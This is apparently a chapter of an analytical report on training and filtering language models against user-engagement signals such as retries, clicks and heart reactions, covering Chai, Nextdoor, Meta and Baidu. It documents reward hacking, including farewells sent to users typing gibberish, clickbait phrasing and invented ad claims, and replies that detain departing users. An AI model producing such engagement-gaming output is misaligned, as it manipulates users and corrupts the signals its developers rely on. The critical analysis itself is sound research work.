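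According to the abstract, the longer conversations led to a gain of more than 30 per cent in retention. The table doesn't support that link, since the 30.3 per cent gain came with conversations only 16.8 per cent longer. Chai chose the joint label, although the test doesn't establish that it is better than the retry label, because the difference between them is within the margins of error. Chai also tried fitting a separate reward model to each signal and adding the scores, which was more complicated to run and no better.

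A retry may be a more useful label than the end of a conversation because a user who retries is judging one reply and still wants to talk. A user may end a conversation out of boredom or just to go to bed, and a reply can prolong the conversation without being good, for example by ending with a question. The experiment did not test this explanation.

Random assignment lets us safely conclude that the filters caused the longer conversations, but not that people enjoyed them. Someone may write more because the story is absorbing, because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding, or because leaving feels awkward. The continuation label gives a 1 to any reply that draws enough further messages, including one that detains a user who has just said goodbye. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Karpas (2026) interviewed researchers about the manipulative designs of companion chatbots at that moment. Chai's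 results don't show that its filter favoured such replies, but the continuation label would not have penalised them.

Retention has a similar weakness. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be. One wrote that they downloaded the app again every time they deleted it. A retention metric counts that person as a success. People who post about addiction are not typical users, so the study can't show how much of a product's retention comes from users like this.

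In *Blending Is All You Need*, Chai's researchers (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) acknowledged that retention may not match what they really cared about, and made time spent their main objective. They reasoned that good conversations keep people for longer, the same assumption behind using conversation length as a measure.

### Subject lines at Nextdoor

Nextdoor emails its users about posts that might interest them. Its subject lines used to be the first few words of the post, which are sometimes uninformative, such as "Hi neighbors". *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) describes how the company tried to improve the subject lines with ChatGPT. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results and adds later experiments.

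When ChatGPT wrote its own engaging subject line for each post, users had 6.5 per cent fewer sessions than with the old subject lines. Nextdoor then told it to extract the most appealing words from the post itself, which reduces the risk of invented content, but sessions were still 2.8 per cent lower. Users also opened push notifications written by ChatGPT 6 to 14 per cent less often than ones that truncated the original post.

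The company used these failures as training data. For each post, one group of users had received the old subject line and another had received ChatGPT's, and the line with the higher click-through rate counted as the winner. This gave about 50,000 examples, and ChatGPT's line won in 40 per cent of them. Nextdoor fine-tuned an OpenAI model to read a post and a subject line and answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the line was engaging. The company used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The model was 66.85 per cent accurate.

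When this reward model selected between the two lines for each post, sessions rose by 1 per cent compared with the old system, weekly active users by 0.4 per cent and advertising revenue by 1 per cent. Nextdoor had 41.6 million weekly users in the second quarter of 2023, according to Digiday's *Why Nextdoor is optimistic about AI-fueled growth despite declining user count*, so a 0.4 per cent gain across all of them would be about 166,000 people.

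A reward model with 67 per cent accuracy can turn a loss into a gain, even though always betting on the old line would have been right in 60 per cent of the training examples. Suppose ChatGPT's line is better for 40 of 100 posts and worse for 60, and every win or loss is the same size. Always sending ChatGPT's line gives a net result of −20. If the reward model is right 67 per cent of the time in both cases, it approves ChatGPT's line for about 27 of the 40 posts where it is better and 20 of the 60 where it is worse, for a net result of +7. The ratio of −20 to +7 is close to that of the measured −2.8 and +1 per cent, although the match is partly luck, since real wins and losses differ in size.

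### Fallback, monitoring and retraining

Nextdoor sent ChatGPT's subject line only when the reward model approved it, and otherwise sent the old one. The company also cut ChatGPT's lines to ten words, the best length in its A/B tests, because ChatGPT sometimes exceeded a length limit set in the prompt.

Users' tastes and the posts change over time, so Nextdoor checked the reward model every day. Two small groups of users kept receiving unfiltered emails, one with the old subject lines and one with ChatGPT's, and the company compared the reward model's predictions with these users' clicks. If accuracy fell by 10 per cent, it retrained the reward model on the new data. The unfiltered groups also received lines that the reward model would have rejected, and data from filtered emails alone could not show whether those lines would have drawn more clicks.

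The threshold for retraining, a relative fall of 10 per cent in accuracy, was rather loose. It allowed the reward model's accuracy to fall from 66.85 per cent to about 60 per cent. If the old lines still won 60 per cent of comparisons, the model would then be no more accurate than always sending the old line.

Nextdoor (2024) described its general method as generating a few variations and keeping the highest-scoring one. For subject lines, however, it chose between only two candidates, the old line and ChatGPT's. The training data contained only comparisons between those two kinds of line, so it held little information about which of several ChatGPT lines would be best.

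This system used unmodified ChatGPT as its generator, with a few examples in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues report that the company improved the prompt through A/B tests, but that the gains stopped after a few rounds.

### How hard a filter can push

Choosing the best of n draws makes any given reply at most n times as likely, whereas training against the same scores has no such limit. If Chai's chatbot wrote a manipulative farewell once in 1,000 replies, best-of-4 could raise that to at most about four in 1,000, however badly the reward model overrated it. Both companies also used far fewer draws than the number at which best-of-n began to reduce the gold score in the controlled experiments.

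The limit applies to each reply, given the conversation so far, so a slight preference for emotional replies can still build up over a long chat. Nextdoor's emails have no such feedback, and its candidates were more restricted, since one was the old subject line and the other came from the text of the post. If the reward model had approved every ChatGPT line, sessions would have fallen by about 2.8 per cent, a drop the company had already measured.

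A filter also can't choose a reply that the generator never writes. Lu and colleagues tested three chatbots of 6 to 13 billion parameters, each with a reward model choosing among its replies, and all three had lower engagement than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. Switching randomly among the three chatbots from one reply to the next produced higher engagement than GPT-3.5, which suggests that more varied replies increased engagement beyond what filtering alone could achieve in this test.

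Filtering takes less compute when the company can reuse the result often. Nextdoor could store one subject line per post and send it to many people, but Chai had to generate new candidates for every message. Serving 70 million replies a day with best-of-4 therefore meant generating 280 million.

Chai soon began training its chatbots on user signals as well. According to the company's timeline, Chai deployed best-of-4 in March 2023 and, two months later, a model trained with PPO to make users less likely to end a session. It moved to best-of-8 in December 2023, then added DPO in March 2024 and GRPO a year later, claiming engagement gains of 20 per cent from DPO and 15 per cent from GRPO. Best-of-8 still makes a reply at most eight times as likely, but after such training that limit is relative to the trained chatbot, which already differs from the original.

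In a June press release, Chai (2026) claimed a 4 per cent increase in day-30 retention from GSPO, a newer algorithm related to GRPO, but did not give the size of the test. If 10 per cent of new users stay for 30 days, detecting an increase that small takes about 88,000 new users in each group.

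## Click-through rate as the reward: Meta's advertisement writer

Meta used a reward model to fine-tune a language model, whereas Chai and Nextdoor first used theirs to choose among a language model's outputs. Meta's researchers trained AdLlama, which rewrites advertisements for Facebook, to produce wording that the reward model predicted would get more clicks. Jiang and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning with performance feedback. It follows the usual steps of training on human preferences, but each preference comes from comparing the measured click-through rates of two texts, each shown thousands of times, instead of from an annotator's opinion.

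AdLlama is a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, an open Meta model. It ran in Text Generation, a feature of Meta's software for advertisers. An advertiser enters a text, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop, and the model suggests other versions. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them, and run up to five versions of one advertisement. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best.

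### Isolating the effect of the wording

*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) explains that in ordinary records of advertisements and clicks, outside influences such as trends over time can affect both the wording and the response. Meta had better data because the pairs described earlier came from an older tool that let advertisers test several wordings while everything else about the advertisement stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions (showings) each, and built about 7 million pairs from them. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model, which ranked similar wordings better than a model that predicted click-through rate directly.

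The pairs may not remove all confounding, because the older tool optimised delivery while the advertisements ran instead of just splitting viewers at random. If it showed one wording to people who click more readily, some of the difference in clicks came from the viewers.

### What 57 per cent accuracy is worth

On pairs outside its training data, the reward model ranked the better text higher only about 57 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. Suppose two texts have click-through rates that differ by g and average m. Choosing at random yields m on average, while choosing by the reward model yields

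$$0.57\left(m+\tfrac{g}{2}\right)+0.43\left(m-\tfrac{g}{2}\right)=m+0.07\,g$$

If two ads have click-through rates of 2.6 and 3.0 per cent, choosing at random gives 2.8 per cent on average and using the reward model gives 2.828, a relative gain of 1 per cent. A perfect judge would gain half the gap between the rates, or 0.2 percentage points, so the reward model's gain is about a seventh of the maximum. The real gain is larger if the reward model is right more often when the gap is wide.

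The 57 per cent also understates the reward model's accuracy, because some of the labels are wrong. If two texts have true rates of 2.7 and 3.0 per cent and 2,000 impressions each, the better one has the higher measured rate only about 72 per cent of the time. A reward model that picked the text with the higher true rate 66 per cent of the time would then agree with the labels 57 per cent of the time (0.66 × 0.72 + 0.34 × 0.28 ≈ 0.57), provided its errors were unrelated to the labels' errors. Texts with more impressions have more reliable labels, so the real correction is probably smaller.

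Fine-tuning can also gain more than a single choice between two texts. If scores and true click rates follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, pairwise accuracy equals

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

and 57 per cent corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.22. A wording that scores two standard deviations above the average for its advertisement is then, on average, 0.44 standard deviations better in true click rate. If the standard deviation between wordings were 10 per cent of the click rate, that would be a gain of 4.4 per cent.

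Jiang and colleagues had about 5.5 million human-written advertisements to use as prompts for PPO. Over that many prompts, the reward model's independent errors largely cancel and a small average advantage adds up, but the policy also learns any error that recurs across advertisements.

### Deciding when to stop

The length penalty curbed the tendency towards overly long texts, but other problems remained. Although PPO reliably raised the reward model's score, the texts became irrelevant or repetitive after a certain number of steps. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation.

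They responded by choosing carefully which checkpoint to release. During training, they also scored the texts with a second reward model fitted to a different portion of the data. Like Anthropic's split-data check, this can expose errors specific to the first model but not errors that both models share.

They also asked people to compare a few texts. People quickly notice an advertisement that repeats itself or describes the wrong product, but they can't tell whether a sensible text will get 3.1 or 3.3 per cent of viewers to click. None of these checks measured clicks, so only a live test could show whether the chosen checkpoint was better.

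### The ten-week test

Jiang and colleagues ran that test from 16 February to 25 April 2024 on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. They randomly assigned 17,217 to AdLlama and 17,632 to an imitation model. Meta had trained the imitation model to copy good rewrites, some by contractors and some by a larger language model that followed instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". AdLlama started from this model, so the test measures the effect of adding reinforcement learning on click data.

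The main outcome was each advertiser's click-through rate over the ten weeks, across all its new advertisements that sought an immediate response such as a click or a purchase. These included advertisements the advertiser wrote without help, so the effect on the texts AdLlama wrote may be larger than the average effect.

The overall click-through rate, all clicks divided by all impressions, was 3.04 per cent for the imitation model and 3.44 per cent for AdLlama, a relative increase of 13 per cent (p = 0.0046). When the researchers adjusted for each advertiser's earlier click-through rate, budget, industry and other characteristics, the increase was 6.7 per cent (p = 0.03). If the two models were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur in about three tests out of a hundred.

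The adjusted figure is safer to rely on. The unadjusted figure weights advertisers in proportion to their impressions, so a few large ones can shift the result. Since adjusting for past performance halved the estimate, part of the raw difference probably reflects which advertisers happened to be in each group. The standard error of the adjusted estimate implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 13 per cent, so the test gives fairly good evidence that AdLlama raised clicks, but only a rough idea of how much.

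Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more text variations than the control group (an average of 19.9, compared with 16.8). The number of advertisements didn't detectably change. Jiang and colleagues take the extra variations as a sign that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions better.

More variations could also raise clicks without any improvement in the writing, because the delivery system has more versions to choose from. Suppose again that the true click rates of wordings vary with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the average. The best of four wordings would then beat the best of three by about 1.8 per cent on average. The increase in variations in the test was smaller than going from three to four, so extra choice probably explains only a small part of the 6.7 per cent.

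### Clicks, purchases and the choice of control

The test did not compare AdLlama with advertisers writing without a model, so AdLlama could beat the other model and still do worse than people. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Alibaba tested product titles from a language model given only a simple prompt, the titles got 9.83 per cent fewer clicks than human-written ones.

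AdLlama's control had also never learned from click data, so a simpler method, fine-tuning a model to imitate the advertisements with the highest click-through rates, might have achieved some of the gain. Chen and colleagues tested that alternative on one platform. A model that imitated the best-performing title for each product got 0.92 per cent more clicks than the human-written titles, while one trained with DPO on pairs from the same live test got 3.48 per cent more.

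The reward did not account for the fact that advertisers choose which texts to run. A text with a high predicted click rate is useless if no advertiser selects it, so Jiang and colleagues suggest weighting the click rate by the probability that the advertiser picks the text. The advertiser's choice is also a safeguard that a chatbot lacks, because someone who knows the product can read each text before the public sees it and reject a strange or false one.

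Clicks are themselves a stand-in for purchases, which advertisers care about more. The researchers used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a usable signal. If 3 per cent of viewers click and 2 per cent of those buy, 2,000 impressions yield about 60 clicks but only 1.2 purchases. The test shows that more people clicked, but clickbait would also increase clicks.

The two groups' advertisements also competed for attention on the same platform. If someone clicks an ad from the AdLlama group instead of one from the control group, the test shows a difference between the groups even though total clicks are unchanged. The benefit to advertisers as a whole could therefore be smaller than the measured difference.

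Finally, AdLlama was trained in a single round on past data. Every text in the reward model's training data came from a person, so the data included no measurements of the kind of text AdLlama would write. Jiang and colleagues propose using the results of AdLlama's own advertisements in further rounds of training, which would also let the model follow new trends and try formats that advertisers hadn't used.

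### Training on live results

Chen and colleagues also trained in one round, but they used click results for generated texts. They thought click data was too noisy and accumulated too slowly to train a separate reward model, so they applied DPO directly to the outcomes of a live test. Their first attempt, with 50,000 pairs, failed, as the generated title got more clicks than the human-written one for only 42.1 per cent of products.

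They traced the failure to products that few people had viewed. A model trained on pairs with at most 100 page views was right on 52.3 per cent of reliable test pairs, compared with 57.6 per cent for one trained on pairs with more than 500. At a click-through rate of 3 per cent, 100 views produce about three clicks, so one extra click can decide which title wins. Luck mattered even more because they included a generated title only if it had beaten the human-written one, which selects for titles that were lucky as well as good.

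For the next attempt, they generated more varied titles by imitating examples that had done well, and tested a million of them for two weeks on 5 per cent of traffic. They ran the same test in parallel on a second group. If a title beat the human-written one in both groups, its pair got full weight in training; otherwise, the pair got half weight. They also gave more weight to pairs with a larger difference in click rate. The resulting model got 4.76 per cent more clicks than the human-written titles, compared with 3.48 per cent more for plain DPO on the same pairs. The model has been in full use since late 2024, with a gain of 1.11 per cent.

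*INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese search company Baidu, keeps an explicit reward model and updates it daily with the latest clicks. The language model drafts descriptions for search advertisements and revises them using comments from other models that check the text. In an A/B test, advertising revenue rose by 0.74 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 1.40).

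The system being replaced already used reinforcement learning with the same rewards, so this test measured the benefit of revising drafts and provides little evidence about the value of fresh click data. Wei and colleagues also report that policies trained with reinforcement learning had predicted click rates of 11 to 12.4 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent for their adaptation of Alibaba's method. These predictions came from a larger click model that they had trained in the same way as the reward model. The larger model probably shares some of the reward model's errors, which favours policies trained against that reward.

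### Exaggeration and repetition

Randomised A/B tests give the cleanest labels. In *Causal Alignment* (2024), Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra fine-tuned a language model on A/B tests of email subject lines. The model's subject lines got higher click-through rates than human-written ones, according to *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*.

Clean labels don't prevent reward hacking, though. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that standard fine-tuning on A/B tests raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7 to 43.7 per cent. In a 2026 talk, Sudhir described a similar result with 32,487 tests from the website Upworthy, where plain DPO made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common. "Shocking" may well have helped in the tests where it appeared, but those tests measured its effect when it was rare. Readers who see it in nearly half of all headlines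 will probably stop noticing it.

Individual tests can also be noisy. In one of Sudhir's examples, two headlines for the same article got 19 clicks from 3,017 impressions and 26 from 2,974. He attributes the second headline's 38 per cent higher click rate to framing, but two equally good headlines would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance.

*Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025) proposes using a language model to suggest and validate reasons why a text attracts readers, then using those reasons to guide fine-tuning. For example, an article may attract readers because its headline leaves a question open, which a writer can do in many ways without calling anything shocking.

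Another Baidu system adds further terms to the reward. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, train with GRPO against the predicted probability that an impression leads to a click and then to a conversion, which is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase. They also reward correct and relevant text and penalise phrases that recur across many advertisements. They compared different sets of rewards after 150 training steps:

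| Rewards in use | Predicted conversion score | Diversity | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128 | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Length, format and predicted conversion | 0.450 | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| All rewards, with penalties on individual tokens | 0.203 | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Adding the conversion prediction to the reward more than tripled the predicted conversion score, but the texts became more alike and less accurate. The complete system produced varied and accurate texts, with a score less than half as high. In live use, it raised the actual rate of clicks followed by conversions by 9.19 per cent over an older model, compared with 5.25 per cent for a model trained by imitation alone. Wang and colleagues did not test the higher-scoring configuration on users, so it is unknown how much of its predicted gain was real.

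Drafts from Wei and colleagues' system show how a click reward can favour false claims. In one example, the model wrote an advertisement offering free shipping on electric pianos, although the seller's page listed only delivery to the door. A checking model flagged the error, and the next draft dropped the claim. The final drafts had an average predicted click rate of 12.4 per cent, down from 12.5 per cent for the drafts before them, while the share that agreed with the seller's page rose from 80 to 87 per cent.

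## Heart reactions as the reward: Meta AI

Meta trained its advertisement-writing model on clicks on texts that thousands of people had seen, but a chatbot's reply has one reader, who usually leaves no reaction. Han and colleagues still fine-tuned the Meta AI assistant on predicted heart reactions, using a method they call reinforcement learning from user feedback. They tested two strengths of this reward on live users, alongside a control model trained in the same way without it. The comparison shows how the hearts and the replies changed as Meta optimised more strongly for this surrogate.

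### Why hearts

Users leave a heart by pressing and holding a message and choosing the emoji. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and associated with long-term satisfaction. Only 0.1 per cent of messages receive a heart, but Meta AI has enough traffic that the researchers could train on 100,000 hearts, which at that rate correspond to about 100 million messages.

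To check whether reactions were linked to long-term satisfaction, the researchers ran a logistic regression of retention on users' first-day reactions. They counted users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after the first day, and controlled for the number of prompts and image requests each user sent on the first day. A heart ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of retention. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds.

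Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. If 30 per cent of users who gave no hearts came back, and the odds of coming back were 8 per cent higher for users who gave a heart to one reply in ten, then 31.6 per cent of the latter group would come back.

This association doesn't show that getting more hearts from someone makes them return. A person who hearts one reply in ten on the first day probably already likes the assistant or is delighted by it because it's new to them. Controlling for the number of prompts accounts for how much people used the product, but not for how much they enjoyed it.

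### What a score of 0.10 means

The classifier was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, fitted to the million replies described earlier. Raising the share of hearts among them to 10 per cent multiplied the odds of a heart by 111 and, since log 111 ≈ 4.7, shifted the log-odds by 4.7. To turn a score p from such a classifier into a real probability q, one subtracts the shift again:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - 4.7$$

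| Classifier's score | Probability of a heart in real traffic |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.018 per cent |
| 0.10 | 0.10 per cent |
| 0.50 | 0.89 per cent |
| 0.90 | 7.5 per cent |

A score of 0.10 therefore describes an ordinary message, and even a reply that scores 0.90 will probably get no heart.

The shift does not change how replies rank, but it can matter when comparing two models by their average scores. Suppose one model scores 0.10 on every reply, while another scores 0.50 on one reply in ten and 0.05 on the rest. The second has the lower average score (0.095), but the corrected scores predict about a third more hearts for it (0.13 per cent against 0.10). Han and colleagues report average scores between 0.022 and 0.029 for their three models, over twenty times the real rate of hearts, which suggests that they did not fully correct for the oversampling.

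On conversations from after the training period, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it scores a random message with a heart above a random message without one 85 per cent of the time. The two messages usually come from different people in different conversations, so part of this accuracy comes from recognising situations in which people give hearts, and choosing between two replies to the same person is harder.

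The researchers examined this problem with a public data set of paired answers, in which annotators had marked the better of each pair. They discarded one answer from every pair at random, labelled each remaining answer 1 or 0 according to whether annotators had preferred it, and trained a classifier on the result. Its accuracy at picking the better answer in new pairs was only 3 per cent below that of a model trained on full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. This is encouraging, but the annotators had judged both answers, so their labels were a more reliable guide to quality than hearts are.

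Han and colleagues found that high-scoring replies were emotional and encouraging, and that many were farewells. The classifier was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, since users rarely give them hearts. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only slightly. The researchers concluded that the classifier was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

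### The check against earlier A/B tests

Before training on the classifier, the researchers tested whether it could predict the results of A/B tests that Meta had already run. They had ten earlier versions of the assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the classifier's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts measured in the A/B tests. With only ten versions, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99.

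A correlation doesn't show that the predicted changes are the right size, since it would still be perfect if every predicted change were twice the real one. Han and colleagues propose using the average score to block releases that would reduce hearts, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The evidence supports that use fairly well, because a release check depends mainly on ranking releases in the right order.

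The 0.95 correlation does not show that the score stays reliable when a policy is trained against it. Meta had not trained any of the ten models directly on hearts, so their scores differed for ordinary reasons, such as a friendlier tone or better answers. A policy trained on the classifier also changes in whatever ways the classifier overrates, and the ten earlier models contained few examples of such changes. The correlation could have been just as high even if the classifier had a serious fault that none of those models exploited.

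Averaging also hides errors on single replies. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a penalty on drift proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward across single replies. If r is 0.3 but a developer instead uses the correlation across ten model averages, 0.95, the factor is 0.31 instead of 0.95, and the penalty is about a third of the recommended strength.

The researchers found similarly high correlations for several other user signals, but warn that this will not always happen. Signals like retention are difficult because they are only distantly related to any particular reply, so a classifier of replies has little to learn from them.

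### Three rewards on separate prompts

Heart reactions were one of three rewards. The other two came from a 70-billion-parameter helpfulness model, trained on annotators' comparisons, and an 8-billion-parameter safety model, trained on experts' comparisons of answers to harmful requests. The policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

Han's team adapted the framework in *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), which gives each task its own prompts and its own reward model. The usual method adds the rewards with fixed weights and scores every response on the sum. *The Perfect Blend* argues against this because weights that suit ordinary questions, such as 90 per cent helpfulness and 10 per cent harmlessness, may lead to risky answers to dangerous ones.

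Han's team did the same. They used instruction and reasoning prompts for helpfulness, prompts designed to provoke harmful answers for safety, and prompts from real traffic for hearts. In all three models, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the model they call moderate and 0.3 in the one they call aggressive. The weights in the last two models add up to more than 1, so hearts made up 9 per cent of the total in the moderate model and 23 per cent in the aggressive one.

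The separation has a drawback for a reward as narrow as hearts. On prompts from real traffic, the choice among the four replies depended only on the heart classifier's scores, so an unhelpful farewell could be selected if it scored highest. Helpfulness training on other prompts could restrain this behaviour only indirectly, and the KL penalty limited drift of every kind.

As another safeguard, Xu and colleagues use what they call judges, which are rules or language models that check each response against a requirement, such as a correct final answer in mathematics or an actual reply to a harmless question. The method treats a response that fails as bad, however high its reward. In their experiments, the coding test scores of PPO without judges dropped sharply after a certain number of steps, while their method kept improving. But they base the requirements on known weaknesses of each reward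 model, so an exploit that nobody has thought of can pass.

### The three-arm test

Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to the three models, with at least a million prompts for each. The table also includes the change in the classifier's average score, calculated from the figures they report.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in average classifier score | – | +18% | +33% |
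| Change in rate of hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A million prompts yield about 1,000 hearts at the baseline rate, so the increases amount to roughly 97 and 280 extra hearts. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 0.7 to 19 per cent for the moderate model and 19 to 37 per cent for the aggressive one. Both intervals assume that prompts are independent. If correlation between reactions from the same user doubled the variance, the moderate model's gain would no longer be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.13), but the aggressive model's still would be.

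The classifier somewhat overestimated the gains, though both predictions lie within these intervals. Its scores therefore still predicted hearts fairly well after the model was trained to increase those scores, at least up to a weight of 0.3.

Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4 and 16 per cent, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. Differences between scores are more meaningful. A drop of 0.25 points implies that the helpfulness model would give a typical baseline answer about a 56 per cent chance of being preferred to an aggressive one, and a drop of 0.07 implies a chance of about 52 per cent.

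Unsafe answers rose by 1.4 and 1.3 points, so the researchers' claim in their introduction that the gain in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" is generous. A rise of that size could easily be due to chance in a test of 1,000 prompts, but that would be unlikely in a test of 10,000. The rise and the slight fall in refusals of acceptable requests are both consistent with the classifier's low scores for refusals. But tripling the weight on hearts made neither change larger, so the evidence that training for hearts made the assistant less safe is weak.

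Weights do not always work as well as they did for hearts and helpfulness. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained two language models, a Qwen and a Llama, to draw up models of business processes, and gave one quality three times the weight of the others. The Qwen model moved partly in the intended direction, but the Llama model did not respond as intended.

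### How much "bye" explains

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The policy therefore learned to write farewells even when the user wasn't leaving. In the clearest cases, users typed gibberish and the aggressive model responded with a goodbye turn after turn.

The word itself explains little of the increase in hearts. Its share of replies rose by 2.1 percentage points in the aggressive model. If each of those replies drew twice the average number of hearts, the overall rate would rise by

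$$(0.028 - 0.0072) \times (2-1) \approx 0.021$$

or about 2 of the 28 points. Even that may be too high, since a farewell to someone who is not leaving probably gets fewer hearts than one at the end of a conversation. On the other hand, many farewells don't contain the word, so sign-offs as a whole could account for more.

Tone probably explains a larger share. Replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. A separate sentiment classifier rated them more positive. Among the most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat, where warmth matters most. But no version of the assistant differed only in tone, so the experiment can't separate this effect from the others.

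Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This may have raised the rate of hearts without making users more satisfied, because the rate is hearts divided by messages and fewer questions could mean shorter conversations. For example, a user who gives one heart in a ten-message conversation produces a rate of 10 per cent, but if the conversation ends after eight messages, the same single heart produces a rate of 12.5 per cent. Han and colleagues do not report whether conversations became shorter. Chai's continuation label had the opposite bias, since it favoured replies that kept people talking.

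The A/B test on hearts did not reveal these problems, and the aggressive model had the best result despite the most obvious reward hacking. Judged by hearts alone, training had not reached the point of over-optimisation, because users' hearts were still increasing at the highest weight. The problem was that hearts are an imperfect measure of a good conversation, a kind of mismatch that Gao and colleagues did not include in their experiments. The researchers found the problem by reading replies and counting words.

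They suspect that the farewells increase short-term approval but reduce long-term engagement, but the published results for the three models don't include retention. The regression on first-day hearts gives little reason to expect a measurable gain. An increase of 28 per cent, from 0.100 to 0.128 per cent of messages, is only 0.028 percentage points. Even if the association were entirely causal, the odds of retention would rise by only about 0.02 per cent. With 30 per cent of users retained, an A/B test would need well over a billion users in each group to detect that. A warmer assistant might still raise or lower retention in other ways. Forecasting the effect from hearts would require a surrogate index, whose assumptions would be hard to defend here.

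### Rewarding hearts only when a reply is helpful

Han and colleagues preferred the moderate model as the better balance, since they saw none of the repetitive farewells in it. Yet "bye" had already nearly tripled there. As a better remedy, they suggest optimising hearts only among replies that the helpfulness model scores highly. With h for the helpfulness score and t for a threshold, one simple form of the reward would be

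$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{heart}}(x,y) & \text{if } h(x,y) \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a useful answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for hearts, while a needless farewell scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.9 for hearts. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on hearts, the useful answer has the higher weighted sum, 0.65 to 0.55. If the weight on hearts rises to 0.6 and the weight on helpfulness stays at 0.7, the farewell scores higher, 0.82 to 0.74. If hearts count only above a helpfulness threshold of 0.6, the farewell earns nothing for its hearts at any weight.

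The closest test of this idea comes from mathematics. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, so the model learned to meet the length limit first, and its accuracy initially fell. Reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. The researchers then gave the length reward only when the answer was also correct. Accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

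Those figures are for their own variant of GRPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding them. In ordinary GRPO, two responses with total rewards of 0 and 1 get the same advantages as two with totals of 0 and 2, so a response that meets both goals is reinforced no more strongly than one that meets only one. With ordinary GRPO, the conditional reward raised accuracy on AIME but lowered it slightly on three of the other four tests. Conditioning is promising, but how well it works depends on the rest of the training method.

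A more important difference is that a program can check a mathematical answer, whereas helpfulness is predicted by another learned model with its own errors. Laidlaw and colleagues object more generally that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints. A helpfulness constraint would probably stop a bare goodbye in the middle of a conversation, but it would do less against a full answer with an affectionate sign-off, or against flattery that annotators also like. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, so many replies made warm to earn hearts would satisfy the constraint.

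The threshold also needs a scale that means the same thing for every prompt, which raw Bradley-Terry scores do not provide. Xu and colleagues have a conversion that would help. They compare each response with a baseline response to the same prompt and use the predicted probability that it is better:

$$R(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar{y})\big)$$

where ȳ is the baseline response. A threshold of 0.5 would then mean "at least as helpful as the old model's reply", whatever the prompt.

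It also matters that the condition applies to each reply. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a common alternative, in which training maximises one reward subject to minimum levels for the others. Those minimums usually apply to averages, which the farewells would hardly change. If each reply containing "bye" were two points less helpful than a normal one, the 2.8 per cent of replies that contain it would lower the average by only 0.056 points.

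Another option is to stop rewarding hearts beyond a chosen level. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes one such method, constrained PPO, which finds the level by training without a KL penalty and comparing the reward with a gold model's scores. Meta would have needed a gold measure other than hearts, such as retention or the judgement of people reading whole conversations, because hearts were still rising when the assistant was saying goodbye to people who had typed gibberish.

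## Fifteen rounds of engagement training: Meta's character chatbots

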